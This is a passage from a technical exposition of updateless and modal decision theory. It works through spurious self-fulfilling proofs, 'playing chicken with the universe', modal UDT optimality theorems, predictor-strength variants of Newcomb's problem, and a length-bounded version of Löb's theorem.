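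The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev writes the problem as a program that runs the agent twice, first to decide whether to fill the closed box and then to see what the agent takes. The agent can read this program but cannot run it, because the two programs would then call each other forever. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u", and takes the action for which it has proved the highest u.

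### Proofs that make themselves true

In logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent is going to take both boxes, then "if I take one box, I get nothing" is true, and so is "if I take one box, I get a billion dollars". An agent that proves the first of these sentences and acts on it will take both boxes, which makes the sentence true, so this can happen even if the agent's axioms are sound.

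Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how to cause this on purpose. The environment gives a utility of 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2. Another program, the searcher, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action leads to utility u and any other action leads to at most u, the agent takes that action. The searcher looks for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5".

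1. Suppose X is provable. Then the searcher finds a proof and hands it to the agent.
2. The proof is valid, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5.
3. This makes the first half of X true. The second half is also true, because the agent takes no other action.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent's system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. The suggester–verifier agent could safely accept proofs from an untrusted source because it started with a definition of each action's expected utility. Slepnev's agent, however, has to derive the effects of its actions from source code that includes the agent's own code, so a valid proof can lead it to a bad action.

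This can also happen by accident. Suppose the environment does a long calculation before it pays the 10. The ordinary proof that action 2 is best has to follow the calculation, but the proof of X does not. A searcher that tries short proofs first may therefore find the proof of X first. If the calculation ended in a payment of 0 instead, the agent would take the right action, but because of a proof that didn't depend on the calculation.

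*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that goes wrong just because its axioms determine the order of its search. An oracle tells the agent whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action, the agent goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. Suppose again that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, and that the agent tries 5 first for action 1 but 0 first for action 2.

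1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes action 1. Then PA also proves that it does not take action 2, and hence that "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 0".
2. The agent tries 0 first for action 2, so it records 0. For action 1 it records 5.
3. So the agent takes action 1.
4. PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent takes action 1.

PA is sound, so the agent does take action 1. Step 2 depends on the order of the search. If PA could not prove what this order is, the existence of a proof of the 0 would not be enough to prove in PA that the agent records it.

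### Doing what you have proved you will not do

Vladimir Nesov found a remedy that became known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before considering any utilities, the agent checks for each action whether its system S proves that the agent will not take it. If the agent finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. If S is sound, it never proves that the agent will not take a given action, because the agent would then take that action and the proved statement would be false.

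In Newcomb's problem, S proves from the environment's code alone that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If S also proved that taking one box pays $42, it would prove that the agent does not take one box, which a sound S never proves. So S proves only the correct amounts, and the agent takes one box. If S proves no amount for some action, Slepnev's agent gives up.

Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent if the rule ever applied, and then accepted a reader's correction that it would only be unsound. For example, the rule applies to an agent that uses the consistent but unsound system PA + □⊥ and first checks the action of taking one box. The system proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that every search for a proof succeeds. It therefore proves that the first check succeeds and that the agent takes one box, so it also proves that the agent does not take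 both. But the system is consistent, so the first check actually fails. The second check finds the proof that the agent does not take both boxes, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000.

A reader suggested that the agent could instead ignore an implication if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its first part. Slepnev replied that he could bring the trap back by changing the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others.

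Benson-Tilsen finds Nesov's rule unappealing because the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. But Benson-Tilsen proves that an agent that searches in a known order can be sure of taking the best action, whatever the payoffs, only if it starts its search for every action with a utility at least as high as any it could get. This has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because a proof that the agent will not take an action is also a proof that the action leads to that utility.

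Benson-Tilsen later extended this to agents that can ask their oracle about actions and utilities in any order and that always halt, whatever the answers. If such an agent does best in every environment that assigns a utility to each action, it must check the actions one after another and take any action that it has provably ruled out.

### Decision problems as modal formulas

Slepnev later restated the theory in provability logic, where a computer can work out what an agent does without an oracle. A modal decision problem has finitely many actions and outcomes, with the outcomes ranked from best to worst. For each outcome, a formula about the agent's action specifies when it occurs, and PA proves that exactly one outcome occurs.

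A modal decision theory has a formula for each action that specifies, in terms of the outcomes, when the agent takes it. Every mention of an outcome must be inside a □, because the agent can reason about the environment but can't run it. The environment can run the agent, so the environment's formulas may mention the agent's action outside a □. Any decision theory and decision problem together determine one action and one outcome. *A primer on provability logic* credits Barasz and colleagues with a proof that such self-referential definitions have only one solution in PA, up to provable equivalence.

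Modal UDT is a decision theory that works as follows:

1. Go through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome go through the actions in order.
2. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", take the action and stop.
3. If no search succeeds, take action 1.

Modal UDT doesn't need a separate rule for playing chicken because its search starts with the best outcome. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The search would then stop at that action, or at an earlier one that provably leads to the best outcome. Since PA is sound, the agent would get that outcome. So either modal UDT gets the best outcome on the list, or PA doesn't rule out any of its actions.

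Suppose that action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10. At height 0 every search succeeds, so modal UDT takes action 1. From height 1 onward, the search for a proof that action 1 yields 10 fails, because action 1 yielded 5 at height 0. The next search succeeds, so the agent takes action 2. If we swap the actions' numbers, so that action 1 yields 10, the agent takes the better action at every height. PA then proves that the agent never takes the other action, and hence that the other action yields 10 too. This doesn't affect the agent's choice, because the search has already stopped.

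A decision problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Writing A_i and B_i for "agent A takes action i" and "agent B takes action i", and P_j for the formula of outcome j, we require that PA prove

(A_1 ↔ B_1) ∧ … ∧ (A_m ↔ B_m) → (P_j(A) ↔ P_j(B)), for every outcome j.

Provable extensionality formalizes the fairness that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's tiling theorem assumes. A problem is always provably extensional if it mentions the agent's action only outside boxes, but it may not be if it mentions the action inside one. For example, one agent might always take action 1, while another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both take action 1, but PA proves this only of the first, so an environment that rewards provable actions can reward them differently.

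Fallenstein and Soares added modal UDT to the Haskell program that computes the results of matches between modal agents. Slepnev later wrote that the theory goes no further, because our world looks more like a cellular automaton than a modal formula.

### Environments that outrun the agent

Even in an extensional problem, it can be hard to work out which action leads to which outcome. Suppose there are two outcomes, good and bad. The agent gets the good one by taking action 1 if PA is consistent, and by taking action 2 otherwise. PA is consistent, so the agent should take action 1.

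Modal UDT takes action 2, which it can do only after failing to find a proof in PA that action 1 leads to the good outcome. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this. PA therefore proves that if the agent takes action 2, PA is consistent and the outcome is bad. This is the only implication of the required form that PA proves, and modal UDT acts on the first one it finds, even when the outcome is bad. If modal UDT searches in PA+1 instead, it proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome and takes action 1.

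Some problems are also designed to defeat a particular agent. The LessWrong user drnickbone described such a problem for any given decision theory, and Fallenstein, who called these problems "evil", formalised them in provability logic. The environment determines what the given theory does on this same problem, then gives the agent the bad outcome if it takes the same action and the good outcome if it doesn't. The problem is extensional, because the outcome depends only on the agent's action, but an agent that follows the given theory always takes that same action and so gets the bad outcome. An agent that ignores the problem and always takes the other action gets the good outcome.

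We can construct the evil problem for modal UDT with PA when there are two actions. Since this agent gets the bad outcome whatever it does, we first work out which action it takes in an environment where the outcome is always bad.

1. At height 0 every search succeeds, so it takes action 1.
2. At height 1, it has no proof that action 1 leads to the good outcome, because at height 0 it took action 1 and the outcome was bad. But it has not taken action 2 at any lower height, so the search for a proof that action 2 leads to the good outcome succeeds, and it takes action 2.
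3. From height 2 onward, both searches for the good outcome fail. The agent then looks for a proof that action 1 leads to the bad outcome. It finds one and takes action 1.

The winning action is always the other one. The table compares this action with the actions modal UDT chooses when it searches in PA and in PA+2.

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
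| Modal UDT with PA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Winning action | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Modal UDT with PA+2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The winning action changes at height 1 and again at height 2, so PA cannot prove which action wins. PA+2 excludes heights 0 and 1, so it proves that action 2 wins. A search in PA+2 finds a proof that action 2 leads to the good outcome, but cannot find one for action 1. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets the good outcome.

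PA+1 is also enough, although it cannot prove that action 2 wins. An agent that searches in PA+1 takes the same action as the one with PA+2 at every height. From height 1 upward, action 2 loses only at height 1, where the agent takes action 1. PA+1 therefore proves that if this agent takes action 2, the outcome is good.

In the discussion of evil problems, one reader suggested that an agent could avoid them by choosing at random, as long as the environment cannot observe its coin tosses. But drnickbone had already described a version with three or more actions, in which the environment rewards the action that the targeted theory is least likely to take. With three actions, that theory wins at most a third of the time. Another objection was that an evil problem is merely a question slightly too hard for the agent, so a rival that succeeds is better informed rather than wiser. The optimality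 theorems below support this objection.

Fallenstein also points out that how badly the defeated agent did depends on what it is compared with. It did worse than an agent that always takes the other action. But if it had taken the other action itself, the environment would have changed the reward in response, and it would still have done badly.

### Two optimality theorems

Fallenstein proved in 2014 that for every provably extensional problem there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA + φ, does as well as any modal agent can. Let f(i) be the outcome for an agent that always takes action i.

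1. Let φ state what f(i) is for every action i.
2. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA + φ proves "if I take action i, I get f(i)" for each i.
3. Let j* be the best of these outcomes. The search stops at j* or at a better outcome.
4. Suppose it stops at outcome j because PA + φ proves that some action leads to j. The agent takes that action, and since PA + φ is sound, it really gets j.
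5. Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i), so none can get more than j*. Hence j is j*.

Self-fulfilling proofs do no harm here, because modal UDT takes the action the proof is about, so the first part of the implication is true. Slepnev's first agent went wrong because it compared actions, and so relied on an implication about an action it did not take.

The theorem is modest by itself because φ already contains the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version that Christiano suggested. Suppose PA + φ is sound and proves which action another decision theory takes on a provably extensional problem and which outcome it gets. Then modal UDT with PA + φ does at least as well on that problem.

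1. Let r be the rival's action and s its outcome. PA + φ proves that the rival takes r and gets s.
2. Since the problem is provably extensional, PA + φ proves "if I take r, I get s".
3. The search stops at this action and outcome, if it has not stopped earlier. Since PA + φ is sound, the agent gets s or something better.

The agent doesn't need to know what its other actions would lead to, or trust the rival's axioms. The first theorem is the special case in which the rival always takes the best action.

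Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that φ does not have to be tailored to the problem, because PA+n always suffices for a large enough n. The truth value of every modal formula without variables stops changing from some height n onward, so PA+n proves either the formula or its negation. A problem has finitely many actions and outcomes, so there are finitely many facts about what each action leads to, and we can choose n large enough for PA+n to prove them all. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* adds that the theorem also covers a version of modal UDT that explicitly plays chicken.

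We can tell how large n has to be by counting boxes, since each box changes its value at most once. If no box changes from one height to the next, everything the boxes depend on has stayed the same, so none changes later. If the environment's formulas contain k different boxes, they have therefore all settled by height k, and PA+k is strong enough. The consistency problem has one box, □⊥, so PA+1 is enough. The evil problem for PA has two boxes that matter, one for each action's search for the good outcome, so PA+2 is enough.

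### Each problem has a sufficient strength, but none suffices for all

For every provably extensional problem, there is some n for which modal UDT with PA+n does best. But no single n works for all problems, because for every n there is a problem on which modal UDT with PA+n fails and a simple agent succeeds.

Let E_n be the evil problem for modal UDT with PA+n. By the same calculation as before, this agent takes action 1 at heights 0 to n, action 2 at height n+1, and action 1 from height n+2 onward. Action 2 therefore gets the good outcome in E_n at every height except n+1. Modal UDT with PA+k gets the good outcome in E_n exactly when k is greater than n.

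1. If k ≤ n, the agent takes action 1 at height k, where it loses. It then takes action 2 at every height from k+1 to n+1, and at height n+1 this loses too. From height n+2 onward, it can no longer prove that either action leads to the good outcome. It finds a proof that action 1 leads to the bad one and takes action 1, which is the wrong choice.
2. If k = n+1, it takes action 1 at height n+1, where action 1 wins, and at height n+2, where it does not. From height n+3 onward it takes action 2. It never takes action 2 at a height where action 2 loses, so it can prove that action 2 leads to the good outcome.
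3. If k ≥ n+2, the agent disregards height n+1. It proves that action 2 wins and takes it.

Adding a true axiom to the agent's system can also lead to a worse outcome if the system is still too weak. Suppose action 1 leads to the good outcome if PA+1 is consistent, and action 2 leads to it otherwise. PA+1 is consistent, so action 1 is the right choice. The table shows what modal UDT does when it searches for proofs in three different systems.

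| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning action | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modal UDT with PA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Modal UDT with PA+1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Modal UDT with PA+2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With PA, all the searches fail, so the agent takes action 1 by default, which happens to be right. With PA+1, the agent proves one implication, that action 2 leads to the bad outcome, so it takes action 2. With PA+2, it proves that action 1 leads to the good outcome. Adding more true axioms to PA+2 does no harm.

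Someone who knows the problem in advance can count its boxes and give the agent a strong enough system. An agent that counts the boxes itself and then picks its own n is still a definite procedure, so an environment can run it and reward the action the agent doesn't take. A modal formula may no longer be able to describe this environment, though.

A system above the whole consistency ladder, such as ZFC, can prove or disprove every modal formula about provability in PA. If ZFC is sound, modal UDT with a search in ZFC does best on every provably extensional problem whose boxes refer to provability in PA. But it fails on its own evil problem, which refers to provability in ZFC. An agent with a stronger system can solve that problem, but fails on the evil problem that refers to provability in its own system.

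## Predictors stronger or weaker than the agent they predict

An environment that runs the agent always predicts its action correctly. A predictor that can only reason about the agent may be unable to determine what the agent will do, and an agent that reasons about the predictor may likewise be unable to determine what the predictor will do.

The usual example is again Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's two arguments, both of which seem valid. The first is that agents who take both boxes usually find the closed one empty, so it is better to take only the closed one. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) puts the expected payoff at $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000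 for taking both. The second argument is that the predictor has already acted, so taking the open box as well adds $1,000 whatever the closed one contains, and the agent should take both.

### A predictor that looks for a proof

Suppose the predictor fills the closed box exactly when PA proves that the agent will take only that box. The predictor then treats the agent as FairBot treats an opponent. An agent that always takes only the closed box gets the $1,000,000, because PA proves that it will do so. Now consider an agent that takes only the closed box if PA proves that the box is full, and takes both boxes otherwise. It also gets the $1,000,000, by the same argument from Löb's theorem that shows two FairBots cooperate.

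Modal UDT does much worse. The table shows what happens when it also searches in PA, with taking one box as its first action.

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes | one box | both | both | one box | one box |
| Closed box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

At height 1 the agent has not yet taken both boxes at any lower height, so it "proves" that doing so yields $1,001,000 and takes both. Because of this, PA cannot prove that the agent takes one box, and the closed box is empty from height 2 onward. By height 4 all the agent's searches fail, and it takes one box by default. In reality, therefore, it leaves the $1,000 behind and gets nothing from the closed box. The result is the same if the actions are numbered in the opposite order, or if the agent searches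 in PA+n for any n. The optimality theorems for modal UDT do not apply, because this environment refers to what PA proves about the agent.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor knows enough about how the agent decides to forecast its choice without running it. The agent can run the predictor to learn what is in the closed box, and once it knows, it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty.

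An updateless agent normally rejects the argument for taking both boxes because the prediction depends on its own choice. Here, the agent can work out the prediction before choosing. It then treats the prediction as settled and accepts the argument.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a similar game between a person and an agent that can simulate people perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The person has heard that the agent is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since anything higher would pay nothing. The person therefore gets more money than the agent, despite being unable to simulate it. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can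 harm an agent.

### Better axioms and more computing power

Either the predictor or the agent can be stronger by having better axioms, with which it may be able to prove that the other reasons correctly, or by having more computing power, with which it can find out what the other concludes. LaVictoire worked out two cases in which each party has one of these advantages.

Both cases use a lemma about programs that return 1 or 2. If ZFC can easily prove that such a program X halts within a known time, then ZFC has a short proof that X returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that X returns 1, then X does return 1, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if X returns 1, PA can prove this by following the computation to its end.

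In both cases the agent searches for proofs as modal UDT does, starting with the $1,001,000 outcome. The predictor fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

In the first case, the agent has stronger axioms than the predictor. It searches for proofs in ZFC, but only up to some large length N, while the predictor can search all proofs in PA.

1. The agent's search always ends, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box.
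2. ZFC therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000.
3. The agent finds no proof of $1,001,000. Together with line 2, such a proof would show that the agent does not take the very action it would then take.
4. It next finds the proof that one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.
5. PA can follow this finite computation, so the predictor finds a proof and fills the box.

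In the second case, the agent and the predictor exchange systems. The predictor searches for ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent can search all the proofs of PA. The lemma now applies to the predictor.

1. Suppose the predictor fills the box. PA can follow the predictor's computation, so it proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof and takes both.
2. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. PA proves this too, so it proves that both boxes yield $1,000 and one box yields nothing. The agent takes both.
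3. ZFC can carry out lines 1 and 2, because it knows that PA is sound and will not mislead the agent. It therefore proves that the agent takes both boxes.
4. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

The prediction is correct in both cases. When the agent has ZFC, it knows that the prediction will match its choice but cannot tell what the prediction is. When it has the larger search, it knows the prediction before it chooses.

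Slepnev remarked that an agent with PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so one might argue that it is right not to rely on the predictor and to take both boxes. But the agent would lose even if it trusted the predictor, because it can compute the prediction. Suppose it kept its unlimited search and used a sound theory that proves ZFC sound. It could still follow the predictor's computation, and if the closed box were full, it would still prove first that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The predictor could not truthfully prove that the agent takes one box, so it would leave the closed box empty.

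### The same two cases without time limits

Jessica Taylor had the idea for a version in which oracles replace the time limits. The weaker system, PA+Π1, consists of the axioms of PA and every true Π1 statement. No program can list these axioms, but a halting oracle can recognise them, because it can determine whether a search for a counterexample ever succeeds. Deciding what PA+Π1 proves requires a second-level oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult a halting oracle.

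The lemma is now that if φ is a combination of Π1 statements, using "and", "or" and "not", then ZFC proves that φ holds if and only if PA+Π1 proves φ. ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound, so if PA+Π1 proves φ, then φ holds. Conversely, suppose φ is true. Each true Π1 statement in it is an axiom of PA+Π1, and each false one has a counterexample that PA can verify, so PA+Π1 proves φ.

First let the agent be modal UDT with a halting oracle for proofs in ZFC, and let the predictor have the second-level oracle for PA+Π1. The agent's choice depends only on which of its searches fail, and "this search finds no proof" is a Π1 statement. By the lemma, ZFC proves that the prediction is correct. If ZFC is sound, the agent takes one box and finds it full.

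If the agent and the predictor exchange oracles, the predictor's decision depends on which of its own searches in ZFC fail. PA+Π1 therefore proves what the predictor decides, and the agent takes both boxes either way. ZFC proves that the agent will do this, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty.

This second-level predictor succeeds where the PA predictor in the earlier table failed. Modal UDT acts on failed searches, and PA cannot prove that a search fails, but PA+Π1 includes each such failure as an axiom. The agent benefits only because its own axioms can prove that PA+Π1 is sound.

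### Two problems that no modal agent can both win

LaVictoire and Herreshoff ruled out a general optimality theorem for environments that predict the agent, using two very simple problems. Each has two actions and a good and a bad outcome. The outcome is good in the first problem if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and in the second if PA proves that the agent takes action 2. An agent that always takes the right action easily wins either problem, but no modal decision theory wins both.

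1. A modal decision theory learns about the problem only through boxes. At height 0 every box is true, so it takes the same action in both problems.
2. Suppose that this is action 1. Then PA cannot prove that the agent takes action 2 in the problem that rewards action 2, because the agent does not do so at height 0.
3. The agent therefore gets the bad outcome in that problem. If it takes action 2 at height 0, it gets the bad outcome in the other.

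Giving the agent stronger axioms does not help. If PA were inconsistent, every system containing PA would be too, so an agent that searched in ZFC would also find all its proofs at height 0.

A stronger predictor can remove the difficulty, because heights below M do not affect what PA+M can prove. Suppose each problem also has a lamp that is green when action 1 is right and red when action 2 is right. An agent can take action 1 if PA proves that the lamp is green, and action 2 otherwise. When the lamp is red, this agent takes action 1 at height 0 and action 2 from height 1 onward. PA cannot prove that it takes action 2, but PA+1 can, so the agent wins both problems if the predictor uses PA+1.

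A reader of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* conjectured a more general result. With N actions, and a problem for each that rewards the agent if PA+M proves it takes that action, some decision theory should win all N problems exactly when M is at least N − 1. This is too optimistic if the problems have no lamp, however large M is. At heights 0 to M the predictor's condition holds automatically, so every problem gives the good outcome, whatever the agent does. The agent cannot use lower heights to tell the problems apart until height M + 2, so it takes the same action in all of them at height M. But what PA+M can prove depends on height M, so PA+M can prove that the agent takes the rewarded action in at most one of the problems.

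Sometimes a stronger agent is enough, as in an example of Fallenstein's. Action 2 always yields the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 yields the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent will not take action 1, in which case it yields the worst. Since PA is sound, any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. Yet modal UDT with PA takes action 2, because PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. This is a side effect of playing chicken with the universe. The agent takes action 1 only at height 0, where PA proves everything, including that the agent won't take action 1. If modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+1, it disregards height 0 and takes action 1, although Fallenstein notes that one can construct a similar problem for each stronger system.

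### Why PA+100 is not enough

LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor somewhat higher on the consistency ladder could always predict an "escalating" version of modal UDT, which uses PA for its first search, PA+1 for its second, and so on. Each search can then rely on the consistency of the systems used in earlier ones. The agent makes only a few searches, so PA+100 seems more than strong enough to determine their results.

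*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* refutes both parts of the conjecture, which covered environments whose payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and PA+100's prediction. The first part was that the prediction is always correct, and the second was that the agent takes the action that is best if the prediction is correct.

In the counterexample to correct prediction, the agent has two actions. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise.

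1. At heights 0 to 100, PA+100 is inconsistent and proves everything, so action 1 pays 10. The agent takes action 1 at all these heights, and at height 101 too, because it has paid 10 at every lower height.
2. At height 101, PA+100 no longer proves that the agent takes action 2, because the agent took action 1 at height 100. Action 1 now pays nothing.
3. From height 102 onward the agent takes action 2.

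In reality the agent takes action 2 and gets 5, but PA+100 cannot prove this because it does not rule out heights 100 and 101. The agent makes few searches, but they are about an environment that refers to PA+100, so its choice settles only after height 100. PA+102 could predict the agent here, but an environment that used PA+102 would delay the choice again.

Swapping the 10 and the 0 refutes the other part. Action 1 now yields 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise. An agent that always takes action 1 gets 10. The escalating agent first searches for a proof in PA that action 1 yields 10. It finds none, because PA cannot rule out that PA+100 is inconsistent and falsely proves that the agent takes action 2. Two more searches fail, and the agent then proves that action 2 yields 5 and takes it, as PA+100 correctly predicts. The agent does worse than one that always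 takes action 1 because it could not prove that the predictor would have been right about action 1.

The post suggests giving the predictor all the true statements of some class as axioms, as in PA+Π1, which adds every true Π1 statement to PA. This would deal with the false prediction, but the agent would still need axioms that prove the predictor sound.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

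An agent that would lose by knowing the prediction might choose before learning it. *Functional Decision Theory* recommends this even when the boxes are transparent. An agent that sees $1,000,000 in one box should still leave the other, because only agents that would do so usually see a full box. Soares and Fallenstein express this as choosing a policy, a rule that specifies an action for each possible observation. In the agent simulates predictor problem, a good policy would be to take one box whatever the prediction turns out to be.

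But the agent in this problem derives the prediction instead of observing it, using its axioms and the predictor's source code, both of which it has from the start. To set this conclusion aside, it must choose its policy before it has drawn all the conclusions it can.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* shows how to do this with a logical inductor, the market in sentences described earlier. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, which determines how it acts on the beliefs from a much longer run. Better axioms and more computing power are no longer separate advantages in this setting, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. The predictor has less time than the agent, but enough to compute which policy the agent chose. If the predictor puts money in the box in proportion to its confidence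 that the agent takes one box, the agent chooses always to take one box. If it fills the box whenever that confidence is at least 95%, the agent can take one box only slightly more than 95% of the time.

The post nevertheless calls the method a dirty trick, because its success depends on when the agent chooses its policy, and the theory doesn't specify when that should be. An agent that chooses too early relies on beliefs that are still unreliable, while one that waits too long already knows the prediction.

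Choosing early also fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows it up exactly when the agent crosses as one of the random experiments it learns from. According to a proof sketch in the post, the agent eventually uses Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is a bad idea, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment. This happens even if it began by correctly believing that crossing is safe when it isn't experimenting. Shortening the first run only postpones the problem, as long as the run's length keeps growing.

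An earlier proposal tries to stop the agent from learning the prediction too soon. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, extends playing chicken to the predictor. The agent takes both boxes if it can prove, within some number of steps, that the predictor has filled the closed box. Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then simply predict that the agent takes both. Nesov answered that the predictor should fill the box, but that the agent should be able to infer within the allotted steps only that the box is full *if* it takes one box. This would put the agent in the same position as the agent with ZFC and a limited search, which knows that the prediction will be right without knowing what it is. It requires the predictor's decision to be hard enough to prove, which the agent cannot arrange by itself.

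If the game is repeated, an agent might learn to avoid heavy computation and take one box, because the closed box is full whenever it does so. This gives it a reason to be predictable only while it expects further games. In its last game, or if it cares little about later ones, it will take both boxes, and even a predictor with modest computing power can predict this.

### Whether the problem is fair

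One can also deny that the agent has done anything wrong. Any decision theory loses in an environment that punishes agents for using it. *Functional Decision Theory* therefore judges theories by "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor ignores an agent's reasons for taking one box.

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* asks whether a decision problem is still fair when the agent can simulate the predictor. The predictor can forecast only agents whose reasoning it can handle, so an agent's way of reasoning seems to matter as well as its choice. One reply lists three formal classes of fair problems, and Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. The classes are single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic.

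Another reply objects that the problem captures something about real bargaining and does not look impossible to solve. If one decision theory did well on such problems and another did well on all the rest, a third could combine them by first identifying the kind of problem and then applying the theory that suits it. This assumes the agent can recognise the problem without making itself unpredictable. In the paired problems, the agent with no lamp eventually finds out which problem it is in, but PA+M cannot prove how it will respond.

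The problem is also arguably fair in a long series of such games, each played with more computing power than the last. A predictor that is a logical inductor would learn any consistent policy from the earlier games, whatever source code produced it, so in the long run only the policy would matter. This argument hardly applies to a single game with fixed axioms.

In that single game, the predictor rewards agents for what it can prove about their actions, so the problem is not provably extensional. This excuses losing one of the paired problems, which is not evidence of a bad decision theory because no modal agent can win both. It does not excuse losing in agent simulates predictor, because an agent with the same unlimited search could ignore that search, take one box, and collect $1,000,000.

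## When strength means how long a proof one can search for

FairBot, PrudentBot and modal UDT act on whatever PA proves, however long the proof is, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. From here on, □_k φ means that PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. Two agents that both use PA can now differ in strength, because the one with the larger k can settle sentences that the other cannot.

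*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes an agent called CUPOD_k, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent defects against it. If it finds one, it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. CUPOD_10 cooperates with DefectBot, because ten symbols are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. With a limit of a billion symbols, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

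A length limit acts much like a weaker system, and raising it has some of the same effect as moving up the consistency ladder. PA cannot prove, for any φ, that PA has no proof of φ. If φ has no proof of at most k symbols, PA can prove this by checking every candidate, but that proof may be far longer than k symbols. An agent with limit k may therefore be unable to prove that a search with limit k fails, while an agent with a much higher limit can.

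### Löb's theorem with a length limit

For any fixed k, PA proves □_k φ → φ even when φ is false, since it can check that none of the finitely many candidates is a proof of φ. A bounded version of Löb's theorem therefore has to cover all limits with a single proof. Critch (2016) uses a formula p[k] with a free variable k, and a computable function f that sets the length limit. Suppose PA proves, for all k above some number,

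□_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k].

If f grows fast enough, PA proves p[k] for all k above some possibly larger number.

How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols it takes to check a proof. If φ has a proof of n symbols, let e(n) be the number of symbols needed to prove in PA that such a proof exists. Let lg k be the number of binary digits of k, which is roughly how many symbols it takes to write k down. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed e(c · lg k). Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is proportional to n, so f(k) only has to outgrow every constant multiple of lg k.

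For the proof, we choose a function g that grows faster than every multiple of lg k but slowly enough that e(g(k)) + 3g(k) stays below f(k). For all sufficiently large k, each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. S[k] ↔ (□_{g(k)} S[k] → p[k]), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □_{g(k)} S[k] → □_{2g(k)} (□_{g(k)} S[k] → p[k]), because we can join a proof of S[k] to one half of line 1.
3. □_{g(k)} S[k] → □_{e(g(k))} □_{g(k)} S[k]. This is P3 with lengths, and the cost of checking enters here.
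4. □_{g(k)} S[k] → □_{f(k)} p[k], from lines 2 and 3, because the combined proof has fewer than f(k) symbols.
5. □_{g(k)} S[k] → p[k], from line 4 and the assumption.
6. S[k], from line 5 and the other half of line 1.
7. □_{g(k)} S[k]. Lines 1 to 6 are one proof for all large k, so applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols.
8. p[k], from lines 5 and 7.

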